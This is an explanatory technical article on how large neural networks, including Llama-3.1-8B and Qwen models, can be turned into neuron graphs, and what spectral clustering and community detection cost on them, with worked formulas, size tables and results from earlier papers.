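# The computational cost of community detection on the neuron graphs of billion-parameter models

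## How a trained network becomes a graph, and how large the graph is

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, and an edge can carry a weight for the strength of the tie. Community detection is the task of dividing a graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with strong ties inside the group and weak ties to the rest of the graph. A partition is a division of all the nodes into groups that do not overlap. Researchers first used community detection on friendship and co-authorship networks, and faster algorithms later made it feasible on graphs with billions of edges.

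A neural network is already close to being a graph. Each neuron multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to other neurons. If the neurons are treated as nodes and the weights as edges, a community detection algorithm can run on the result. This takes little computation for a small image classifier but a lot for a language model with billions of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The amount depends mostly on how the graph is constructed before the algorithm runs.

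Researchers look for communities of neurons to understand what a network does. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) notes that people who analyse a modular system can inspect its modules one at a time and then combine what they learn. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 458,752 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, too many to study individually. Single weights are also hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated pipeline found readable descriptions for 0–3% of the influential weights in ordinary models, against up to 20–30% in models trained to have very few nonzero weights. Groups of neurons might be a better unit of study than single neurons or weights. But a neat partition does not guarantee useful parts, because,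 as *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out, "modularity" in graph theory differs in important ways from what an engineer means by a system of functional modules.

### Scoring a partition

Two triangles joined by one edge form a simple example graph. It has n = 6 nodes and m = 7 edges, all of weight 1. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges, so the two nodes on the joining edge have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. The natural partition makes each triangle a community.

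The normalized cut, or n-cut, adds up over all groups the share of a group's edge weight that leaves it:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges between group $X_i$ and everything outside it, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees in the group. Each triangle has volume 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and one edge that leaves, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. A lower n-cut means a better division. Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut as a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge-ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to edge weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups k, or 1/7 here. The analyst has to fix k beforehand, because a single group containing every node has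 an n-cut of zero.

Modularity compares the edges inside each group with the number that the node degrees alone would lead one to expect:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{e_c}{m}-\gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

In this formula, $e_c$ is the number of edges inside community c, $K_c$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees, and γ is a resolution parameter, normally 1. A higher γ gives more and smaller communities. A higher Q means a better division into communities. In the example, each triangle holds 3 of the 7 edges and half of the total degree, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, about 0.36.

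The Constant Potts Model (CPM) drops the comparison with degrees and charges a fixed price for every pair of nodes in the same group:

$$H=\sum_c\left[e_c-\gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right]$$

where $n_c$ is the number of nodes in community c. At γ = 0.5 each triangle contributes 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the total is 3. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe γ here as a density threshold: communities should be denser than γ inside, and sparser than γ between one another. In the example all three possible edges inside a triangle exist (density 1), while only one of the nine possible edges between the triangles does (density 1/9), so the two-triangle partition is the best one for any γ between those values. Readers who check the modularity figure against that paper should know that its formula has a factor 1/2m in front. It gives 5/14 only if $e_c$ counts every internal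 edge twice, whereas the CPM formula needs each edge counted once.

Moving one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group makes every score worse. The n-cut rises to 0.70, modularity falls to 0.12 and CPM falls to 1.5.

Modularity and CPM treat small communities differently on large graphs. Merging two communities that share one edge changes modularity (at γ = 1) by $1/m - K_1K_2/2m^2$, which is positive when 2m exceeds $K_1K_2$. So whether modularity keeps two small groups separate depends on the size of the whole graph, including parts unrelated to them. In a ring of triangles, each joined to the next by a single edge, every triangle has a degree sum of 8 and the ring has four edges per triangle, so merging two neighbours raises modularity once there are more than eight triangles. Under CPM the same merger changes the score by 1 − 9γ, whatever the length of the ring. This defect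 of modularity is known as the resolution limit, and Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed CPM as a simple score without it. In a graph of a billion unit-weight edges, merging two communities that share one edge raises modularity if each has a degree sum below about 45,000, so modularity at its usual setting can easily merge small groups.

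Finding the best partition is NP-hard for both n-cut and modularity, so exact solutions are impractical on large graphs. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix to find an approximate n-cut solution. The Louvain and Leiden algorithms increase modularity or CPM by moving nodes between groups.

### What an edge can stand for

The weight graph is the easiest to build because it needs only the file with the model's weights and no data. Filan and colleagues join two neurons in adjacent layers by an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. They leave out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. Absolute values are used because the community detection algorithms expect non-negative edge weights, but as a result the graph doesn't distinguish a neuron that excites its neighbour from one that suppresses it.

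A co-activation graph joins neurons that are active on the same inputs, so building one requires running the model on a data set. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran image classifiers on a validation set, recorded every neuron's activation before the nonlinear step, and weighted each edge by the squared Spearman (rank) correlation between its two neurons. Any two neurons can correlate, whatever their layers, so this graph is much denser than a weight graph of the same network. Evidence from small networks suggests that such graphs carry information about the task. In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021), the communities of an activation graph aligned with the sets of neurons typical of particular classes, and modularity mostly rose with training accuracy, more clearly in later layers.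 However, a correlation does not show that one neuron affects another, because both may respond to the same feature of the input.

The co-attribution graph is the most demanding in data, and it comes closest to what the model uses to make a prediction. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B from ten million text prompts. For each prompt they gave every neuron the score

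$$a=\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial h}\right|$$

where h is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y\mid x)$ is the probability of the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The derivative measures how sensitive that choice is to the neuron, so each prompt costs a backward pass through the model as well as a forward one. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how many prompts each pair of neurons shared. Raw counts favour neurons that score highly everywhere, so the edge weight is a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies would produce. Suppose that two neurons each make the list for 1% of ten million prompts. If they were independent they would meet on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32, and would need roughly 1,250 shared prompts to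 reach the minimum z-score of 8 that Shilov and colleagues set.

A partition only shows which neurons are grouped together in the graph, however the edges are defined. The usual test of whether a group does anything is ablation, which means switching its neurons off and seeing how the network's output changes. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) did this with communities in small networks, replacing a community's outputs with their averages over the training data and measuring the change in each network output. Shilov and colleagues set activations to zero instead. This is simple, but some neurons are rarely at zero, so part of the damage may come from giving later layers unusual inputs. A group is necessary for a prediction if removing it spoils the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives when the group is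 kept and the neurons around it are removed. Either result needs a comparison, because removing enough neurons of any kind does harm. Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

### The residual stream

In the simple layered networks that Watanabe and colleagues studied, a unit connects only with units in adjacent layers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are connected differently. Each transformer layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, often called an MLP, whose hidden units are the MLP neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every block takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that vector instead of passing it directly to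 the next block. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

A neuron in layer 3 of a 32-layer model writes into a vector that layers 4 to 32 all read. The graph could connect that neuron only to neurons in layer 4, or to neurons in all 29 later layers.

One solution is to make the coordinates of the residual stream into nodes. Each neuron then has an edge from every coordinate it reads and an edge to every coordinate it writes, and the edges are the stored weights, with no matrices multiplied together. But the coordinates are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one can rotate it, and rotate all the matrices that touch it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. (This treats the rescaling step at the start of each block as part of the neighbouring weights.)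 Yet such a rotation changes practically every edge of the graph and may well change the partition.

The other solution leaves out the stream. Because reading and writing are both linear, the direct effect of an earlier neuron on a later one is the product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights, summed over the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they exist between any two layers, however far apart. A rotation cancels out of the product, so these edges do not depend on the choice of coordinates. That is a strong argument for using them, though many of them may mean very little. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that grew from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million when all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs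 were written out. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, and removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error). The experiment used a tiny model and learned features instead of neurons, so it applies to Llama only by analogy. It does suggest that a large virtual weight is poor evidence of a working connection, which is a problem for a weight graph because magnitudes are the only evidence it contains.

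The same question arises in a milder form for image classifiers with skip connections, where one unit can feed several layers. Hod and colleagues treated such a unit as several separate neurons. In a 32-layer transformer, that rule would copy each MLP neuron once for every later layer it can reach, turning 458,752 neurons into about seven million.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers under a constraint that forces most weights to zero, about 99.9% of them in the sparsest models. Their graph is the most detailed graph of a transformer discussed here. Each node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one coordinate that a block reads or writes, and each edge is a nonzero weight. Rotating the coordinates would make the zero weights nonzero, so the coordinates are no longer arbitrary in these models.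 But each model has to be trained this way from scratch, the training is inefficient, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

### Counting nodes and edges in Llama-3.1-8B

The 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) has 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096 and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer. The counts below are calculated from these three numbers and cover only the MLP blocks.

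Graph A is the version with residual coordinates as nodes. The residual stream has 33 layer boundaries (one before the first layer and one after each of the 32), which gives 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 coordinate nodes. Adding the 458,752 neurons makes 593,920 nodes. Llama's MLP uses SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two resulting sums, one of them after a nonlinear step. If the two weights between a coordinate and a neuron are merged into one edge, for instance by adding their absolute values, every neuron has 4,096 edges in and 4,096 out, and the graph has 3,758,096,384 edges, or 3.76 billion. Keeping the two input matrices separate would raise this to 5.64 billion. The stream also carries each coordinate forward unchanged from one boundary to the next, which adds 131,072 skip edges. These are few by comparison, but their weight matters. The analyst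 has to choose it relative to the learned weights, and a large value will pull each coordinate's 33 copies into the same community.

Graph B has only neurons as nodes, and its edges are the virtual weights between all pairs of layers. There are 496 pairs of layers, each with 14,336² possible connections, or about 102 billion edges in total. Keeping only the edges between consecutive layers would reduce this to 6.4 billion but discard 94% of the direct connections.

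A full co-activation graph is slightly larger than graph B because neurons in the same layer can correlate too. It has 105 billion pairs.

A standard way of storing a graph lists each edge under both of its nodes, with four bytes for the neighbour's number and four for the weight. At 8 bytes per edge per direction, graph A takes about 60 GB. The model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the graph is nearly four times as big as the model, but it still fits in the memory of one large server. Graph B takes 1.6 TB, and storing its edges is harder than computing them. Multiplying out all 496 pairs of layers, with both sets of input weights, takes under 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add steps, which an accelerator that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 17 seconds. Algorithms that only multiply the edge matrix by vectors could in principle use the original, much smaller weight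 matrices without storing graph B. Taking absolute values of the edge weights rules this out, because the absolute value of a product of matrices does not split back into the factors.

For a model with L layers, width d and f neurons per layer, graph A has 2Ldf edges and graph B has L(L − 1)f²/2. The first expression is two thirds of the MLP's parameters, so it follows the parameter count closely. The second has no d in it. With the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen models as *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists them, the same arithmetic gives:

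| Model | Parameters (billions) | MLP neurons | Graph A edges (billions) | Graph B edges (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.09 | 396,288 | 1.62 | 76 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.02 | 350,208 | 1.79 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 530,432 | 3.80 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 8 | 458,752 | 3.76 | 102 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.19 | 442,368 | 3.62 | 95 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 30.5 | 4,718,592 | 19.3 | 10,901 |
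| Llama 3 405B | 405 | 6,709,248 | 220 | 22,328 |

Graph A has between 0.44 and 0.63 edges per parameter in every model. The size of graph B tracks model size poorly. The 3B model has a larger graph B than the 4B model, and Qwen 2.5 7B has a larger one than either of the 8B models. The most extreme case is Qwen 3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that splits each MLP into 128 small blocks and uses eight of them for each token. It has less than four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but more than a hundred times as many edges in graph B.

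Knowing that a "billion-parameter network" was partitioned therefore tells us little about how much computation was involved. The same Llama model can yield 3.76 billion, 6.4 billion, 102 billion or 105 billion edges, depending on how the graph is built. If it is a co-attribution graph, its size depends on the number of prompts and the thresholds, and hardly on the number of parameters.

### Attention heads

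All of these counts leave out attention, which in Llama-3.1-8B holds another 1.34 billion weights (again a calculation). Adding them would make graph A only about a third larger, but they are left out mainly because attention is hard to represent as fixed edges between neurons. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from some tokens to others. Elhage and colleagues separate what a head copies from where it copies it. What it copies is determined by a fixed linear map, which could enter a graph as ordinary weighted edges. Where it copies is a pattern that the head computes afresh for every text by comparing pairs of tokens, and no single weight corresponds to that pattern. The same two neurons may therefore have a strong connection through a head in one sentence and none in the next. A head also connects a neuron at one position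 in the text with a neuron at another, whereas a node in graph A or B stands for a neuron at every position at once.

Some graphs do include attention. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their sparse models closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. Two MLP neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head in a later layer carries that information to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. However, they found it by pruning a sparse model for one narrow task, and each circuit they interpreted took a researcher about a day.

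Shilov and colleagues worked with a full-sized model and no chosen task, and used only MLP neurons. They looked only at the last token of each prompt, explicitly to avoid the complications of groups that span several positions. They acknowledge that this leaves out some connections. With a prompt such as "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at those digits' positions, and others may do the addition at the equals sign, but the graph cannot connect the two sets.

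## Spectral clustering of image classifiers

Later work on clustering weight graphs follows the approach of two papers on image classifiers. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) clustered small fully connected networks. The 2021 paper by Filan and colleagues superseded it, using more groups and adding networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All of these graphs were small. The same algorithm could in principle run on a graph of Llama-3.1-8B, and the compute required depends on how each step scales with the number of nodes n, edges m and groups k.

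### How the algorithm works

Let A be the n × n matrix of edge weights, and let D be the matrix with the node degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalized Laplacian is

$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D-A)$$

Suppose every node has a number. Multiplying the list of numbers by this matrix subtracts from each one the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that the multiplication only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, nodes joined by heavy edges have similar numbers, and the list varies mainly between weakly connected parts of the graph.

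The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and makes them the columns of a table, so that each node has a row of k numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the rows into k groups. It places k centres, assigns each row to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so researchers usually run k-means several times and keep the best result.

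In the graph of two triangles joined by one edge, the first eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and the same value at every node. The second has eigenvalue 0.205. Its value is 1 at the two outer nodes of one triangle and 0.59 at its bridge node, and the other triangle has the same values with a minus sign. With k = 2, k-means separates the two triangles. The third eigenvalue is 1.17, which leaves a wide gap after the second.

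Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the n-cut minimization problem, in which a node's membership can be any real number instead of yes or no, and k-means then turns those numbers into groups. The minimum of the easier problem is the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues, and no partition into k groups can have a lower n-cut. For the two triangles, this lower bound is 0.205, and the best partition has an n-cut of 0.286.

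Filan and colleagues set k = 12 and used the implementation in scikit-learn, a Python library, with the ARPACK eigenvalue solver. The 2020 paper had used a different solver and only four groups, partly to save computation.

### Small networks and their shuffled controls

The small networks classify images of 28 × 28 pixels and have four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Including the 784 inputs and ten outputs, each network has 1,818 nodes and 399,872 edges (calculated from the layer sizes). After ordinary training, pruning set 90% of the weights to zero, which left about 40,000 edges.

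A low n-cut means little by itself, because any uneven set of weights allows some partition that is better than average. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network in the same way, 50 times for each trained network. Shuffling preserves each layer's sparsity and distribution of weights, so a difference in n-cut must come from how training arranged the weights. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges of the graph instead.

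The table gives some of their results at k = 12, averaged over five training runs. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and L1 regularization penalizes the total size of the weights.

| Pruned network | n-cut | Shuffled controls | Runs below all 50 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |
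| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 | 10.063 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.462 | 10.034 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.133 | 3.603 ± 0.213 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.341 | 7.977 ± 0.206 | 5 of 5 |

The result is clear for fully connected networks without L1 or L2 regularization (L2 penalizes the squares of the weights), but it doesn't hold for the small convolutional networks, which were less clusterable than their shuffled versions. In the 2020 paper, five of ten pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout had a higher n-cut than all 320 controls.

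The effect is also small where it exists. In a version of the MNIST experiment with ten groups and no dropout, the mean n-cut was 7.137 for the trained networks and 7.397 for their shuffles. All ten trained networks scored below all 320 shuffles, and the difference is about seven standard deviations of the shuffled scores, but it is only 3.5% of the n-cut. In terms of probability, an edge-end drawn from a random group leads out of that group 71.4% of the time in a trained network and 74.0% of the time in a shuffled one. For ten equal groups chosen without regard to the weights, the figure would be about 90%. Most of the improvement on 90% therefore also occurs in shuffled networks, and training accounts for the remaining 2.6 points.

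Filan and colleagues also planted communities in some networks. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, weakened the weights between neurons with different tags and strengthened the others. After training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had an n-cut of 5.750, compared with 9.200 for their shuffled versions, with no loss of accuracy. The method can therefore detect a large difference, and the difference produced by ordinary training was less than a tenth as large.

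Further experiments suggest that the small effect comes from learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels had nearly the same n-cut as their shuffles (9.336 and 9.326) when there were too many images to memorize. When there were few enough to memorize, the n-cut was 8.746, against 9.154 for the shuffles. Filan and colleagues also made images of two digits side by side. When the label was the sum of the digits modulo 10, so that a network could process the halves separately before combining them, the pruned networks had an n-cut 0.72 below that of their shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit, the difference was 0.11. They also expected a network trained on a mixture of two unrelated data sets to be more clusterable than one trained on either alone, but its n-cut lay between the two.

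*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tested whether the communities affect accuracy. It divided a network trained on pictures of clothing into ten communities and ablated the part of each community that lay in a single layer. As a control, it ablated 100 random sets of the same number of neurons from that layer. Ablating some parts lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than ablating any of the 100 random sets did. Many other parts had a detectable effect of less than one point or were too small to count. The paper warns that it gives almost no understanding of what any community does.

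### When a low n-cut is an artefact

Some networks trained with L2 regularization had an n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues found that these networks' partitions were extremely unbalanced, with small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained the networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

This failure is easy to produce because a group with no edges to the outside adds nothing to the n-cut, however small it is, and each disconnected piece adds an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If eleven tiny fragments break off, they and the main body account for the first twelve eigenvectors. The algorithm then returns the eleven fragments and one group containing almost the whole network, with an n-cut of zero. The very low scores of some shuffled controls, such as 2.72 for the L1 networks, may have a similar cause, since scattering a few large weights at random can leave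 small groups that are only weakly connected to the rest. Anyone who removes edges from a large graph before clustering it should therefore check the group sizes as well as the n-cut.

The results also depend on k, the number of groups. With two groups, no pruned MNIST network beat all of its shuffles. With four, seven of the ten networks trained without dropout did, and with seven or ten groups, all of them did.

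### Networks trained on ImageNet

In a convolutional network, Filan and colleagues treat each hidden-layer channel, the output of one filter applied across the whole image, as a node. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that connects them. They leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end. As a result, the graphs are far smaller than the networks. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, but its thirteen convolutional layers have only 4,224 channels, with about 1.6 million edges between them (calculated from its published layout).

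Clustering was less stable on these networks, probably because of their size, so Filan and colleagues ran k-means from 100 random starts instead of the default ten. They also doubled the number of shuffled controls to 100. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 4.2% |
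| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1% |

Five of the six networks had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99 of its own. This is little evidence that the communities are strong. ResNet-34's n-cut is 57 standard deviations below those of its shuffled versions, but the difference is under 1%, because the shuffled scores hardly vary. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut of the six networks, but its shuffled versions also score far lower than those of the other networks. Its low score therefore comes mainly from the architecture, which sends information through parallel branches, and hardly at all from the learned weights.

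### What each step costs

In the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the second to fourth eigenvalues to make the networks more clusterable. They tried this only on a very small network, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and gave the computational burden of calculating eigenvalues as the reason. In a footnote, they add that most of this burden came from a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. Because the burden arose in training, it doesn't indicate how the computation needed for clustering scales, and a count of operations is more informative.

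The most direct method stores the Laplacian as a full n × n table and computes all its eigenvectors, which takes work that grows as n³. For the 1,818-node network, the table takes 26 MB. For graph A, the version of Llama's weight graph that has residual coordinates as nodes, n is 593,920 and the table takes 2.8 TB at eight bytes per entry, although only about 2% of the entries are nonzero. The computation takes several times n³ operations, where n³ is about 2 × 10¹⁷. An accelerator that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 35 minutes for every n³ operations, so memory is the greater obstacle.

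Lanczos iteration, which avoids the table, starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. At each step it subtracts the new vector's components along the earlier vectors. After t steps it has t mutually perpendicular vectors, and solving a small t × t problem gives the best approximations to eigenvectors that can be built from them. The eigenvectors at the ends of the spectrum, which include the ones that spectral clustering needs, usually converge first. ARPACK uses a version that restarts periodically so that the stored vectors do not fill the memory.

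The computation uses the graph only in matrix-vector products. Each product takes four operations per edge, one multiplication and one addition in each direction, or about 15 billion operations on graph A. *Fast Eigenspace Approximation using Random Signals* (2016) gives the cost of the restarted Lanczos method as O(k²n), but this formula suits graphs with few edges per node, and graph A has more than 6,000. With k = 12, k²n is only about 86 million, so the matrix-vector products account for most of the cost.

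The number of products the solver needs depends on the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th eigenvalues, because repeated multiplication separates two eigenvectors more slowly when their eigenvalues are closer. Power iteration, the simplest method, needs a number of products roughly proportional to 1/gap, while for Lanczos iteration the number is roughly proportional to 1/√gap. If the k-th eigenvalue is 0.70 and the next is 0.71, reducing the unwanted part by a factor of 1,000 takes about 900 products with power iteration and about 45 with Lanczos iteration. With a gap of 0.0001, it takes about 90,000 and 430.

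Strong communities produce a wide gap, as in the example of the two triangles. When communities are weak, their eigenvalues lie close to the many that come from random variation, and the gap can be tiny. A tiny gap slows the solver and also makes the partition unstable, because a slight change in the weights can mix the k-th eigenvector with the next one. This instability might partly explain the inconsistent results on ImageNet networks, though Filan and colleagues did not report the eigenvalues.

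After the eigenvectors are computed, each pass of k-means compares n rows of k numbers with k centres. This takes little computation at k = 12 on graph A, where a hundred restarts of thirty passes each take about as much in total as fifty matrix products. But twelve groups would average almost 50,000 nodes each. Groups of about 60 nodes would require k = 10,000, and then a single pass would take 6 × 10¹³ steps and the eigenvectors alone would fill 48 GB.

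Each shuffled control must be clustered too, which multiplies the computation. The main comparison in the 2020 paper involved 60 trained networks with 320 shuffles each, or 19,260 clusterings in total. The number of shuffles also limits how low the p-value can be, because a network that is more clusterable than all N of its shuffles has a p-value of 1/(N + 1). With 50 shuffles the lowest possible p-value is about 0.02, and reaching 0.001 requires 999.

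For graph A with k = 12, the total computation is still modest. This estimate assumes 500 products per partition, which allows for a small gap. Reading the 60 GB graph takes longer than the arithmetic, about 0.02 seconds per product on an accelerator with a memory bandwidth of three terabytes a second. One partition then takes ten seconds, and the partition with 100 shuffled controls takes about 17 minutes, not counting k-means and the shuffling. A processor that reads 100 GB a second would need over eight hours for the same work. No experiment described here has tested these estimates, but they suggest that computation is a poor reason not to cluster graph A into 12 groups.

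### Absolute values and graph B

Each edge of graph B is a virtual weight, the inner product of what one neuron writes and what a later one reads. If the edges could keep their signs, a solver could multiply by the whole matrix without storing them. It would add up what all earlier neurons write and have each later neuron read the sum. One product would take about 15 billion operations, the same as on graph A.

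Absolute values prevent this. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and one neuron writes (1, −1) while a later one reads (1, 1). The virtual weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the graph has no edge there. Taking absolute values before multiplying would instead give 1 + 1 = 2. The solver must therefore compute each inner product before taking its absolute value, which means handling every pair of neurons separately. In graph A, each edge is a stored weight or a sum of two, so taking absolute values adds almost no computation.

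One can either store all 1.6 TB of graph B or recompute its edges for every product. Each recomputation takes about 17 seconds, so 500 products take a little over two hours for one partition and almost ten days with 100 controls. Squaring the virtual weights instead would also make them non-negative, and because sums of squares factor, each product would take about 6 × 10¹³ operations. But squaring gives large weights much more influence and may change the communities.

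A general shortcut seems unlikely. *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (Alman, Chu et al., 2020) studies graphs whose edge weights are a function of the distance between two points. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, it proves that very accurate multiplication in almost linear time is possible only if a polynomial of low degree closely approximates that function. Polynomials approximate the absolute value badly because of its kink at zero, but the theorem does not strictly cover inner products, so this is only an analogy. The paper also gives a fast way to build a much sparser graph when edges are absolute inner products. That construction uses one vector per node, but a neuron in graph B has two, one for reading and one for writing.

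### Cheaper approximations

Nyström sampling computes only part of the matrix. It picks nodes at random, calculates their edges to all other nodes, and estimates the remaining edges by assuming that the matrix has low rank, meaning that a few columns nearly determine the rest. For graph B, 1,000 sampled neurons would require 459 million virtual weights, or 1.8 GB. Macgregor (2023) notes in *Fast and Simple Spectral Clustering in Theory and Practice* that the method lacks rigorous guarantees for the clustering it returns. Accuracy is a particular concern for small communities, because a uniform sample of 1,000 neurons has an 88% chance of containing no member of a given community of 60.

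Compressive spectral clustering uses the whole graph without computing eigenvectors. In *Compressive Spectral Clustering*, Tremblay, Puy and colleagues (2016) filter a few random vectors to preserve the part belonging to the first k eigenvectors and suppress the rest. The filter is a polynomial of order p in the Laplacian, so applying it takes p matrix-vector products per vector. Each node's values in the filtered vectors replace its eigenvector entries. They run k-means on a random sample of about k log k nodes and extend the labels to the whole graph by interpolation. They tested the method on graphs of up to a million nodes.

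Their theorem guarantees that, with an ideal filter and enough random vectors, the distances between nodes stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of those in ordinary spectral clustering. For graph A with ε = 0.5, the bound requires roughly 950 vectors for a failure probability of about one in 600,000. That is far more than the twelve eigenvectors they would replace, so the guarantee is useful only when k is in the thousands, although fewer vectors may be enough in practice. The sampling step also requires that the group indicators lie close to the space of the first k eigenvectors and that a uniform sample be large enough to include the smallest groups. The method also depends on the eigenvalue gap. *On Consistency of Compressive Spectral Clustering* (2017) lists estimating the k-th eigenvalue as the first step, because the filter has to cut off just after it. A narrower gap requires a sharper cutoff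 and therefore a higher order p.

A third approach stops power iteration early. Boutsidis, Gittens and Kambadur (2013), in *Spectral Clustering via the Power Method*, proved that a small number of iterations on k vectors gives a k-means score close to the one from exact eigenvectors. Macgregor reduced the number of vectors from k to about log k. His algorithm multiplies random vectors by the matrix I − N/2, where N is a symmetric form of the normalized Laplacian with the same eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − λ/2, so the eigenvectors with small λ shrink most slowly. In the two-triangle graph, ten multiplications keep 34% of the second eigenvector and only 0.02% of the third. The halving is important for neural networks whose edges run only between adjacent layers, because their Laplacian also has an eigenvalue of 2, whose eigenvector separates odd layers from even ones. Without the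 halving, this eigenvector would not shrink and would remain mixed with those that identify communities.

Macgregor recommends log k vectors and 10 log(n/k) multiplications for each. For graph A with k = 12, that means three vectors and 108 multiplications each, or 324 in total, which is hardly better than Lanczos iteration. With k = 10,000, it means about 410 multiplications, while Lanczos iteration needs at least 10,000 because each multiplication adds only one vector. In his experiments, the method also saved more time on the graph with more clusters. On a graph of 20,000 handwritten letters with 26 clusters, it cut the time from 29 seconds to 0.4 with no loss of accuracy. On a graph of 70,000 MNIST images with ten clusters, it cut the time only from 2.7 seconds to 2.0, and agreement with the true labels dropped from 0.61 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

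### How strong the communities have to be

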